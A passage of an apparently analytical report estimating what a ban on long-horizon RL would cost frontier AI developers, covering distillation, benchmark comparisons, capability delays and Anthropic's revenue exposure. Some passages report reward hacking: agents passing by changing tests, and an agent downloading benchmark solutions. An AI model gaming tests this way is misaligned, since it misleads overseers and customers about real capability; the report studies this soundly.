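Keeping only successful runs is also a round of outcome selection. The simplest case is a model that copies itself. Write π(τ) for the probability that the model produces a run τ, and R(τ) for the result, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If the model trains on all its own runs, it learns nothing on average, because it already produces those runs with exactly those probabilities. If it trains only on the successful ones, the first update follows

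average over runs of R(τ) × ∇ log π(τ),

where ∇ log π(τ) is the change in the model's parameters that makes run τ more likely. RL with a pass-or-fail reward follows the same average direction on a given task. The methods diverge afterwards, because only RL keeps collecting new runs.

The calendar repair shows the effect of keeping only successful runs. Patching the screen succeeds 40% of the time, and changing how the program stores dates succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose the teacher patches the screen in 70% of its attempts and changes the storage in the other 30%. It succeeds 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52% of the time, and 46% of its successful runs use the storage change. A student that copied those runs perfectly would change the storage 46% of the time and succeed in 58% of its attempts. If each student became the teacher for the next, the next two students would succeed 65% and 71% of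 the time. Further rounds would approach the 80% that RL would aim for.

A student can therefore outperform its teacher, and experiments confirm this. The Nebius model nearly doubled its score by training on its own successful runs. Zeng and colleagues' student scored 38.0%, beating three of its teachers, DeepSeek-V3 (32.4%), Qwen-2.5-Max (31.4%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (20.0%), which together supplied about 45% of the successful runs. It scored slightly below the newer DeepSeek-V3-0324 (38.8%), and Zeng's team gave no comparable score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the teacher that solved the largest share of the training tasks. Pooling the successes of several teachers can produce a student better than the weaker ones, but these results do not show that the student can beat the best one.

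Selection also cannot teach a student anything that no teacher does. If none of the recorded runs touched the date storage, filtering them would not reveal that option. RL can similarly miss options the agent never tries, but it keeps generating new attempts as the agent improves.

This makes the restriction hard to draft. If it allows developers to train a model on its own successful runs for unlimited rounds, they can recover much of what RL provides. They would also bring back the incentive to cheat, because the filter keeps runs that passed by cheating. If it forbids filtering by results, a developer without a stronger teacher model must learn what good work looks like from judges or people.

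Training without filtering out failed runs may do little harm when the teacher model is good. Tao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 14,600 successful runs, and it scored 40.4%. Removing about 500 poor-quality runs, such as those that passed by changing the tests, gave 41.0%. Adding 4,000 runs in which the teacher found the right files but failed to fix the bug gave 42.2%. The differences are too small to rank the three mixtures, but the failed runs did no visible harm. None of these experiments trained a student on every run the teacher produced.

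A leading company that accepted the restriction would still own the models it had already trained with RL. It could train its next model on their recorded runs, and the new model might surpass them if it started from a stronger base. The loss in the first year could therefore be modest. It would probably grow as the recordings became outdated and rivals kept improving their agents on longer tasks, unless the company found a new source of good examples.

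### People as teachers

Skilled people are the obvious source of training data that doesn't depend on long-horizon RL. Developers already have huge amounts of finished code written by people, along with records of changes. Singhal and colleagues tested how much this material helps an agent. Midtraining their smaller model on 100 billion tokens without any agent runs raised its SWE-bench Verified score after SFT from 59.7% to 60.5%. When agent runs made up a tenth of the 100 billion tokens, the score was 63.5%.

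A record of changes shows an engineer's final work but leaves out the searches, failed attempts and commands that led to it, which are what an agent has to learn. To collect those steps, a company would have to pay engineers to be recorded while they work. Ideally, the engineers would also write down their reasoning as they went, because the model being trained learns from the text that comes before each action.

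Recording engineers' work might not be expensive for a frontier company. Zheng and colleagues selected about 3,200 runs, a tenth of their total. If each run were a day's work by an engineer at an assumed $100 an hour, recording that many would cost about $2.6 million. At the same rate, a set as large as NVIDIA's 430,000 runs would cost about $344 million. The smaller figure is optimistic because it leaves out runs that would be discarded, though engineers following instructions should produce a higher share of good runs than a model does.

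None of these teams tested SFT on recordings of people, so it is unclear how well an agent would learn from them. People use different tools from agents, skip steps that seem obvious, and work more slowly. Copying alone would also limit an agent to human skill.

### Distillation between companies

Copying stronger models is valuable enough that governments now dispute it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

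Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), cited an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. All three accounts come from parties with an interest in the answer, and the sources for the first two are anonymous.

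Published research supports parts of both accounts. Some Chinese teams openly use American models as teachers. Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Kunlun took about 46% of their successful runs from OpenAI and Google models. Moonshot's Kimi-Dev learned to work as an agent from Claude's recorded runs, but it needed very few because Moonshot had already taught it the component skills. The number of copied runs is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's ability came from copying. Chinese developers also run their own long-horizon RL. Tencent's T1, for example, gained more from RL than from SFT.

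Copying also goes from China to America. NVIDIA's student model learned mostly from a Chinese model that Z.ai had released under a licence permitting such use.

The answer affects how much the restriction would set back a company behind the frontier. If Washington is right, such a company could give up long-horizon RL and stay close by copying the leaders' models for as long as it had access to them. If distillation is only one factor, the company would lose the progress that comes from its own RL and fall further behind than the few months that now separate the best open-weight models from the best closed ones.

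## Estimating the cost at frontier companies from public traces

Experiments on open models show what RL adds at the scale a research team can afford. Frontier companies spend far more, and none has published scores for matched models trained with and without long-horizon outcome rewards. Outsiders have to infer the difference from what companies publish, such as test scores, technical reports and release dates.

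Part of the inference is arithmetic. In the cost formula, a company's published score, U, can stand for the best unrestricted recipe. Nobody knows P, the best score that a permitted recipe could reach, but it must be at least as high as any score that a permitted recipe has already reached with no more computing power. Hence

cost ≤ U − best score that a permitted recipe has reached so far.

Every good model trained without long-horizon outcome rewards lowers this upper bound. A lower bound above zero is much harder to establish, because even if every known substitute failed, a better one might still be possible. Estimates from the other methods can be too high or too low.

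### Models that skipped RL

*K2-Horizon* trained its flagship with RL, but took two smaller models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, straight from midtraining to SFT. The 32-billion-parameter model completed 62.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model used as a reference, completed 80.4%. If the restriction permits this recipe, Anthropic would lose at most about 18 points on this test at Fable 5's level. The loss would probably be smaller, since Anthropic could apply the same recipe to a much larger model.

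This bound holds only if the restriction allows distillation. Most of the recorded runs came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, whose developers use RL. The team relied less on selecting runs by their results. For 220 billion of the 270 billion SFT tokens, it used every recorded run, successful or not.

On long tasks, the same method gives a much looser bound of about 54 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, also trained without an RL stage, trailed GPT-5.5 by that much on the DeepSWE benchmark.

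### Releases that share a pretrained base

Pretraining uses most of the computing power, so developers often build several models on one base. When two of them differ mainly in RL, the gap between their scores approximates what RL added.

The coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 agent on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with about a trillion parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on code, a short SFT phase and then large-scale RL in the same scaffold that customers use. The reward depends mainly on the quality of the finished code, with smaller rewards and penalties for style, communication and wasted effort.

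The restriction would clearly forbid this RL stage. When a run grows too long for the model to take in at once, the agent summarizes its work and continues from the summary, sometimes several times. Every token in the run, including the summaries, gets credit for the final reward. If a summary at action 100 leaves out a detail and the run fails at action 300, training makes summaries like that one less likely.

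Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own sessions, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixes in several programming languages, from 65.1% to 73.7%. One reason may be that CursorBench tasks are larger. Their median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests. The scaffold also affects the scores. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would reduce the gain to less than one point.

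The 25-point gain on CursorBench includes the effect of the extra pretraining, which a restricted developer would keep. Cursor also designed the test and trained the agent in the scaffold used for it. Both facts inflate the gain as an estimate of what RL added. But the gain also leaves out whatever Moonshot's own RL contributed, because Kimi K2.5 was already a finished agent.

RL can also influence training stages that do not use it directly. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and Tsinghua University, describes a model trained with SFT, then with RL for reasoning, for agents and for general conversation. The agent stage used more than 10,000 software tasks with automatic checks. But the developers had already used RL-trained expert models to improve the recorded runs for SFT, and in the last stage they trained the model to match earlier versions of itself, including versions that had been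 through RL. An estimate that removed only the agent stage would therefore leave much of RL's influence in place and understate what developers would lose under a strict restriction.

Later versions of a model suggest how much a developer can change it after pretraining. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and *K2-Horizon* lists GLM-5.2 at 753 billion. Both have 40 billion active for any one token, so they may share a base model. If GLM-5.1, the version in between, shares it too, then GLM-5.2's lead over GLM-5.1 of 28 points on DeepSWE and 4 points on SWE-bench Pro came from later training. New SFT data probably accounts for some of that lead.

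An older comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, relied on larger-scale pretraining and, unlike OpenAI's o-series, did not learn through RL to reason at length before answering. GPT-5, released that August, had this training. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test scores into one index, found that the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 equalled about a year of average progress at the frontier.

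The one-year gap is a poor estimate of what long-horizon RL contributed. The two models may not share a base, and if GPT-5 is the smaller model, RL contributed more than the gap suggests. But the gap may also overstate the contribution of long-horizon RL, because much of the RL in the o-series rewarded reasoning within a single reply, which a cap on actions would permit.

### What the computing power buys

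The amount of computing power a company uses for RL indicates how much it expects to gain from it. If the company divides its computing power sensibly, it gains about as much from the last unit used for RL as from the last unit used for anything else. Because returns diminish, the average gain per unit across the whole RL stage is higher than the gain from the last unit.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours to study how quickly returns diminish. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, gives their formula as

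score(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B),

where C is the computing power spent on RL, r₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the amount that brings half the total gain, and B describes how sharply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 40%, its ceiling is 70%, M is 4 units and B is 1. Spending 20 units on RL raises the score to 65%, and doubling that to 40 units raises it only to 67.3%. Someone who saw only the last doubling would credit RL with about 2 points, though the first 20 units had added 25.

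The curve also shows how a cap on episode length can look harmless in small experiments. Khatri's team found that allowing longer outputs raises the ceiling but slows early progress. Suppose a model trained on short episodes has a lower ceiling of 60% but needs only 1 unit to get half its gain.

| RL computing power (units) | Long episodes (%) | Short episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 50 |
| 20 | 65 | 59 |

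A research team with one unit would conclude that the cap helps, while a company with 20 units would lose 6 points by accepting it. Extrapolating from the small run is also risky. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to early training and found that how well the curves predicted later training varied with the training tasks and the test.

RL's published share of computing power depends heavily on the unit. RL took about a third of the days in the *K2-Horizon* flagship's post-training, but that understates the computing power involved because the team trained copies in parallel. Measured in tokens, RL looks negligible. The copy specializing in tool use trained for about 100 rounds of 2,048 attempts, averaging roughly 15,000 tokens each, for a total of about 3 billion tokens, against 330 billion for SFT and 15.1 trillion for pretraining.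 But each RL token takes much more computing power, because the model has to generate its part of the run one token at a time and wait for its tools to respond.

A restricted developer would use the freed computing power for other things, including extra attempts at each task. In the flagship's RL on office work, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 73.3% to 89.3%. Before training, it already succeeded on 90.7% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts. A developer with a reliable way to recognize success could therefore match the trained model's single-attempt score without RL by making up to 32 attempts on the hardest tasks.

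That trade works only if RL mainly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do. Cheng's team trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. RL usually raised the success rate on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter model had rarely solved, RL increased that share from 34% to 51%. Cursor found that both the average result and the best of several attempts improved throughout Composer 2's training. Where RL extends what a model can do, as it seems to have done in the last two cases, extra attempts would recover only part of the loss.

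### The gap between predicting text and acting

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does so:

perplexity = exp(loss),

where the loss is the same average that SFT lowers, here taken over every token of a test text. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. RL rewards success at tasks, so it can improve an agent without improving its perplexity. If two models predict text equally well but one is a much better agent, the difference must come from somewhere other than better text prediction, and RL is an obvious candidate.

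Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), after OpenAI's leaders had suggested using perplexity to set limits on AI capability. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limits based on it would push developers towards more RL. The last point implies that Anthropic expects RL to keep adding capability even when developers can't improve text prediction.

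Teams disagree about how strongly a model's ability to predict code is linked to its ability as an agent. Cursor's researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same small SFT stage and the same RL. The versions that predicted code better also earned more reward after RL. At NVIDIA, Singhal and colleagues found that predicting held-out code better did not reliably lead to better agents after SFT. The results may differ because NVIDIA also changed the mix of data, while Cursor varied only the amount of training.

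RL accounts for only part of the gap, because SFT also turns a text predictor into an agent. The *K2-Horizon* flagship scored 37.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the end of midtraining, 46.1% after RL and 70.2% after the final SFT, so RL added 8 of the 32 points. Before RL, the agent got stuck in 12.9% of its attempts, repeatedly sending interrupt commands to a stalled terminal. RL barely changed this (11.6%), but SFT on recordings of agents that waited brought it below 1%. However, none of the flagship's RL used terminal tasks, so a company that trained on them directly would probably gain more than 8 points from RL.

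### Changes in the pace of progress

Another approach is to check whether AI progress changed pace when companies began to use RL heavily. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and this shift to RL began.

If RL caused the whole acceleration, the frontier made 3.8 years of progress at the old pace in two years. Without RL, it would have made 1.8 years' less progress, a gap that takes about 11 months to close at the new pace. This estimate overstates the loss if other advances contributed to the acceleration, or if short episodes produced much of the gain. It understates the loss if progress from pretraining was slowing at the same time and RL hid the slowdown.

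METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR stressed how uncertain this is. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or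 because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The assessment does not separate RL from other causes. A program can check well-specified tasks, so they suit outcome rewards, and we would expect faster progress on them if RL were responsible. Better pretraining or more computing power could have the same effect. METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI systems helping with the research, but that estimate does not show which training methods they improved.

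METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

### Turning a gap into months

METR's time horizons can turn a capability gap into a delay, as explained earlier. To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model tasks that take people different lengths of time and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

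chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon at 50% success, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1 and a restricted agent's horizon is a quarter of its rival's.

| Task length, compared with the rival's horizon | Rival succeeds (%) | Restricted agent succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91 | 71 |
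| Equal | 50 | 20 |
| Four times | 20 | 6 |

If horizons double every four months, the restricted agent is two doublings behind, or eight months. The next table repeats the calculation for other doubling times.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Delay from a fourfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | The longer-run trend | 14 months |
| 5 months | The longer-run trend sped up by 40%, as Epoch AI found from October 2024 | 10 months |
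| 3.5 months | A trend fitted to more recent models | 7 months |
| 2.1 months | Four months divided by Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration | 4 months |

The 3.5-month figure is the table's most recent direct estimate of the doubling time. The 2.1-month figure assumes that time horizons sped up as much as Anthropic's index did, which nobody has shown. Newer measurements may also be less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

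The S-shaped curve also allows a rough conversion of benchmark scores. Rearranging it with β equal to 1 gives

ratio of horizons = (U ÷ (1 − U)) ÷ (P ÷ (1 − P)),

where U and P are now the stronger and the weaker model's success rates on tasks of the same length. The next table applies this to the public comparisons, with a doubling time of 3.5 months.

| Weaker and stronger model | Test | Scores (%) | Ratio of horizons | Delay (months) |
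|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1, 73.7 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3, 61.7 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 | CursorBench | 36.0, 61.3 | 2.8 | 5 |
| *K2-Horizon* 32B (no RL), Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.6, 80.4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (no RL), GPT-5.5 | DeepSWE benchmark | 15.7, 70 | 12.5 | 13 |

These estimates are crude, since each test mixes tasks of different lengths and β varies between models. The last two comparisons also reflect every other difference between the models, such as size. Even so, the estimates for shorter tasks are between two and five months, while the estimate for long tasks is more than a year.

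The delay estimates hold only if the restricted developer keeps improving as fast as its rivals. The time it needs to catch up to today's frontier depends on its own doubling time. If the restriction lengthened that doubling time from 3.5 to 7 months, closing a fourfold gap to today's frontier would take 14 months instead of 7.

Weaker agents could cause such a slowdown by giving less help with research. Suppose Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.72. A restricted company that got half that help would move at 1.54 times the old pace and lose about another two months relative to the frontier every year.

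### Which way the errors run

| Method | Reasons the estimate may be too high | Reasons it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Models that skipped RL | A frontier company could train a larger model with the same recipe | The recorded runs came from models trained with RL |
| Releases that share a base | New data and extra pretraining also raised scores | The earlier version may already have had RL |
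| Spending on RL | The freed computing power would have other uses | Diminishing returns make the last unit look like the average |
| Text prediction against agent skill | SFT and scaffolds account for part of the gap | RL may have covered few of the skills in the test |
| Changes in the pace of progress | Other advances happened at the same time | RL may have hidden a slowdown elsewhere |

Results from small models probably understate RL's value at the frontier. Khatri's team found that a larger model, with 17 billion parameters active for any one token, needed a sixth as much RL compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model. If that pattern continues, a frontier model gets more from each unit of RL compute than the open models do. But it also starts from a stronger base, which could leave less to gain on ordinary tasks.

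Benchmarks that models have nearly mastered hide differences between models. Cursor's team noted that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although the two were further apart on broader tests. OpenAI stopped reporting that benchmark after finding that frontier models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. If a restricted model had seen the same fixes, it would have the same advantage, which would further shrink the measured gap between it and frontier models.

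Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem, since every model fails most of the tasks. *Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) contains 69 software projects of 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a request with a time budget of two to four hours, such as upgrading an interpreter to the next version of a programming language. The agent starts each step from the code it wrote in the earlier ones and must pass every step to solve the project. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, solved the project in 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the 69 projects, no model succeeded.

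Small losses on each step also compound in chained tasks like these. The projects average 8.3 steps, so if every step were equally hard and independent of the others, an 18.5% success rate would mean passing each step about 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a restricted agent that passed 75% of steps would complete only about 9% of the projects, about half the original rate.

Cheating can also distort the comparison. The *K2-Horizon* team had another model review 500 successful Terminal-Bench runs by the flagship, and that model flagged 24 as reward hacking. In some, the agent had downloaded the benchmark's solutions. Counting the flagged runs as failures lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. If long-horizon RL makes such shortcuts more common, some of the score lost under the restriction would have come from cheating, which customers do not want.

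The main reason to expect a smaller loss is that nobody has tuned permitted recipes at frontier scale. Cursor and Zhipu AI designed their earlier training stages to prepare models for RL, and a company that gave up RL would redesign those stages. Public scores cannot show how much of the loss this would recover, because they come from companies that had no reason to try it.

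## Revenue and valuation that depend on autonomous agents

A developer that falls several months behind loses money only if customers pay for the ability its agents lack and would go elsewhere to get it. The best evidence on both points comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic is also more exposed to this loss than most developers, since it sells mainly to businesses and its best-known product is a coding agent. Google would lose a smaller share of its revenue under the same restriction because it earns most of its money from advertising.

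### Anthropic's revenue and valuation

On October 26, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to list their shares in the United States. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure for the same period of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A week later, Anthropic filed an amendment with third-quarter results. The table uses quarterly figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the figures for early 2026 are calculated from them by subtraction.

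| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | | |
| October–December 2025 | about 2.0 | about 47% | |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | about 130% | −1.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | +1.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 |

The figure for late 2025 is an estimate. According to the research firm Sacra, customers who spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Total revenue for those 12 months was therefore about $35.3 billion. Subtracting the $33.2 billion that came in the last nine months leaves about $2.1 billion for the last three months of 2025.

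Fast-growing companies also quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $14 billion in February 2026, according to The State of AI, and $47 billion in late May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By October 31 it was about $81 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)).

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. The IPO and a private sale to large investors together raised about $119.5 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Reuters had calculated a valuation of at most $1.02 trillion from the proposed prices, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). The higher share price explains only a small part of the difference,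 and the rest presumably arises because Reuters counted only shares already outstanding. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, investors paid about $18.50 for each dollar of run-rate revenue.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

Two of Anthropic's products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, are plainly agents. Its S-1 describes Claude Code as a coding agent that plans, writes, tests and debugs code across large projects. Claude Cowork does similarly extended office work, reading files and moving between applications to finish a task. Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in January 2026 and wrote that its adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same point after launch, as Rijo reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

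The only clear figure for one product's share of revenue is from February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion, about 18% of a $14 billion total. Enterprises accounted for more than half of Claude Code's run rate.

This share understates how much revenue came from agents, because companies can also buy access to Claude through its programming interface (API) and build their own agents. The investment firm InterCapital describes the API as Anthropic's largest channel by revenue. If a bank uses the API to run its own agent that repairs software all night, none of that spending counts as Claude Code revenue. Cowork was also only weeks old in February.

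Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue has probably risen since then, but later figures are harder to use. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, still put Claude Code at $2.5 billion "and growing" in an analysis of the second quarter. Dividing that by May's run rate of $47 billion gives a share of 5%, but only because the $2.5 billion figure was months out of date. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, CNBC attributed the company's growth in 2026 largely to Claude Code. If "largely" means at least half of the increase from $14 billion to $81 billion, Claude Code now brings in at least $36 billion a year, or 44% of the total. The word "largely" is weak evidence for that number, but it does suggest that 18% is too low.

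Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each enterprise Claude user who does not write code, according to the S-1. Ten million such users would bring in less than $9 billion a year, or 11% of the $81 billion October run rate. Coding users must spend much more on average, or Anthropic would need an implausible number of customers to reach that run rate.

Revenue depends on autonomous agents partly because of how the companies charge. Since April 2026, enterprises have paid the listed API price per token for both Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026). An agent that works for hours reads and writes far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion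 dollars on Claude in one month.

The 74% of revenue that comes from customers spending at least $100,000 a year can serve as an upper limit on the agent share. Some of these customers do not use agents. A firm paying $75 a month for each of 112 office workers would pass the threshold, and others use the API to sort documents or answer customers' questions in a single reply. The agent share is thus somewhere between 18% and 74%. New figures may not narrow this range, because Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application in September.

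Rivals' exposure is harder to estimate. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July. Anthropic had passed $47 billion by then, so OpenAI's share was probably below $53 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much came from Codex. ChatGPT subscriptions presumably make OpenAI less dependent on agents than Anthropic. Cursor is at the other extreme because its whole business is a coding tool.

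### How customers reacted when Anthropic's lead shrank

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's models had performed poorly for a time compared with competitors' models. Users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that was the main cause of the slowdown, customers respond within months to a modest difference in quality, and a developer that accepted the restriction could expect a similar response.

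Part of the slowdown is due to the higher starting point. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Had it risen by $6.8 billion again, growth would still have dropped to 59%. The actual increase was $1.4 billion smaller.

Lower prices explain $0.6 billion of the shortfall. Anthropic gave that figure for the effect of cheaper new models and contractual discounts, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That leaves about $0.8 billion, or 5% of the quarter's revenue, for every other cause. But a steady pace is a lenient standard for a company whose revenue had more than doubled in each of the two previous quarters. If revenue had doubled again, it would have reached $23.1 billion, and the shortfall would have been 27% of that.

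Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer, though the previous year's revenue gives little support for them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was higher than in the first half of that year ($1.38 billion against $1.16 billion). If two-thirds of the first-half revenue came in the second quarter, revenue grew by about 79% that summer, compared with about 47% in the autumn. But the company was then growing from a small base, and enterprises had not yet moved to paying by the token. Now that they have, Anthropic loses revenue when their engineers take holidays.

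*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a surge in the company's run rate in October. Customers returning from holiday could have caused it, and so could a better product. By late October Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Ehsan also noted Anthropic's warning in the filing that growth might slow sharply.

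Two further explanations are unrelated to the models' capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's data-retention terms for its Fable models put some customers off. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. It spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A company losing customers would have had little reason to pay that premium, unless it wanted the extra capacity for training.

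Spending growth seems to have slowed most among Anthropic's largest customers. According to Sacra, its five biggest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue ($8.3 billion) over the first nine months of 2026, but only 21% ($3.6 billion) in the third quarter. They therefore spent $4.7 billion in the first half, or 29% of revenue for that period. If their share was the same in both quarters of that half, their spending rose only about 6% from the second quarter to the third, from about $3.4 billion, while spending by all other customers rose about 64%.

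This is the strongest sign in the accounts that some buyers react quickly, though it rests on rounded percentages and on the assumption of an even share. If the five had kept pace with other customers, they would have spent about $5.5 billion, but they spent roughly a third less. Very large buyers can afford to test every new model and divide their work among several suppliers. They can also train a replacement from an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Composer 2. Some may instead have cut their AI budgets. In June, Axios had reported complaints about cost and a warning from Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential".

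Other evidence suggests that most customers stay. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, was about 900% in September. But this measure can miss recent changes. A customer that raised its spending twelvefold by June and then cut it by a quarter would still have a retention of 900%.

PitchBook's analysts argued that Anthropic's protection against rivals comes from Claude Code, not from its lead on benchmarks. They put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%, and companies had built it into the automated systems that test and release their software. Replacing it means rewriting instructions, retraining staff and repeating security reviews. But API customers pay for what they use with no minimum commitment, so they can send the next task to a different model without breaking a contract. Nearly half of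 Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers can also buy competing models.

### An estimate of the revenue at risk

These figures make it possible to estimate what Anthropic might lose if it alone accepted the restriction:

revenue at risk = R × a × l × s,

where R is annual revenue, a is the share that comes from agents, l is the fraction of agent revenue that needs long-horizon ability, and s is the fraction of that revenue whose buyers would switch.

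Nobody has published l, the share of revenue that comes from long runs. In the public comparisons in the previous section, models with less or no long-horizon RL were two to five months behind on shorter tasks and more than a year behind on long ones, so customers would mainly notice the difference on long runs. Those runs could be rare and still bring in most of the revenue. If nine sessions in ten cost $1 each and the tenth runs for hours and costs $20, the long session accounts for $20 of every $29, or 69%. If most users ask Claude Code for quick edits, l could be much lower. The low case assumes 25% and the high case 60%.

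The third quarter suggests a range for s, since revenue fell short by 5% to 27%, depending on the standard of comparison. Some of that shortfall had other causes, but the quality gap was also small and brief. A restricted developer's gap would last longer and might widen, so the range used for s is roughly double those figures.

| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue (R) | $81 billion | $81 billion | Run rate on October 31 |
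| Share from agents (a) | 18% | 74% | Claude Code in February; all customers spending over $100,000 |
| Part needing long-horizon ability (l) | 25% | 60% | Assumption |
| Part whose buyers would switch (s) | 10% | 50% | About twice the third-quarter shortfall |
| Revenue at risk per year | $0.4 billion | $18 billion | |
| Share of all revenue | 0.5% | 22% | |

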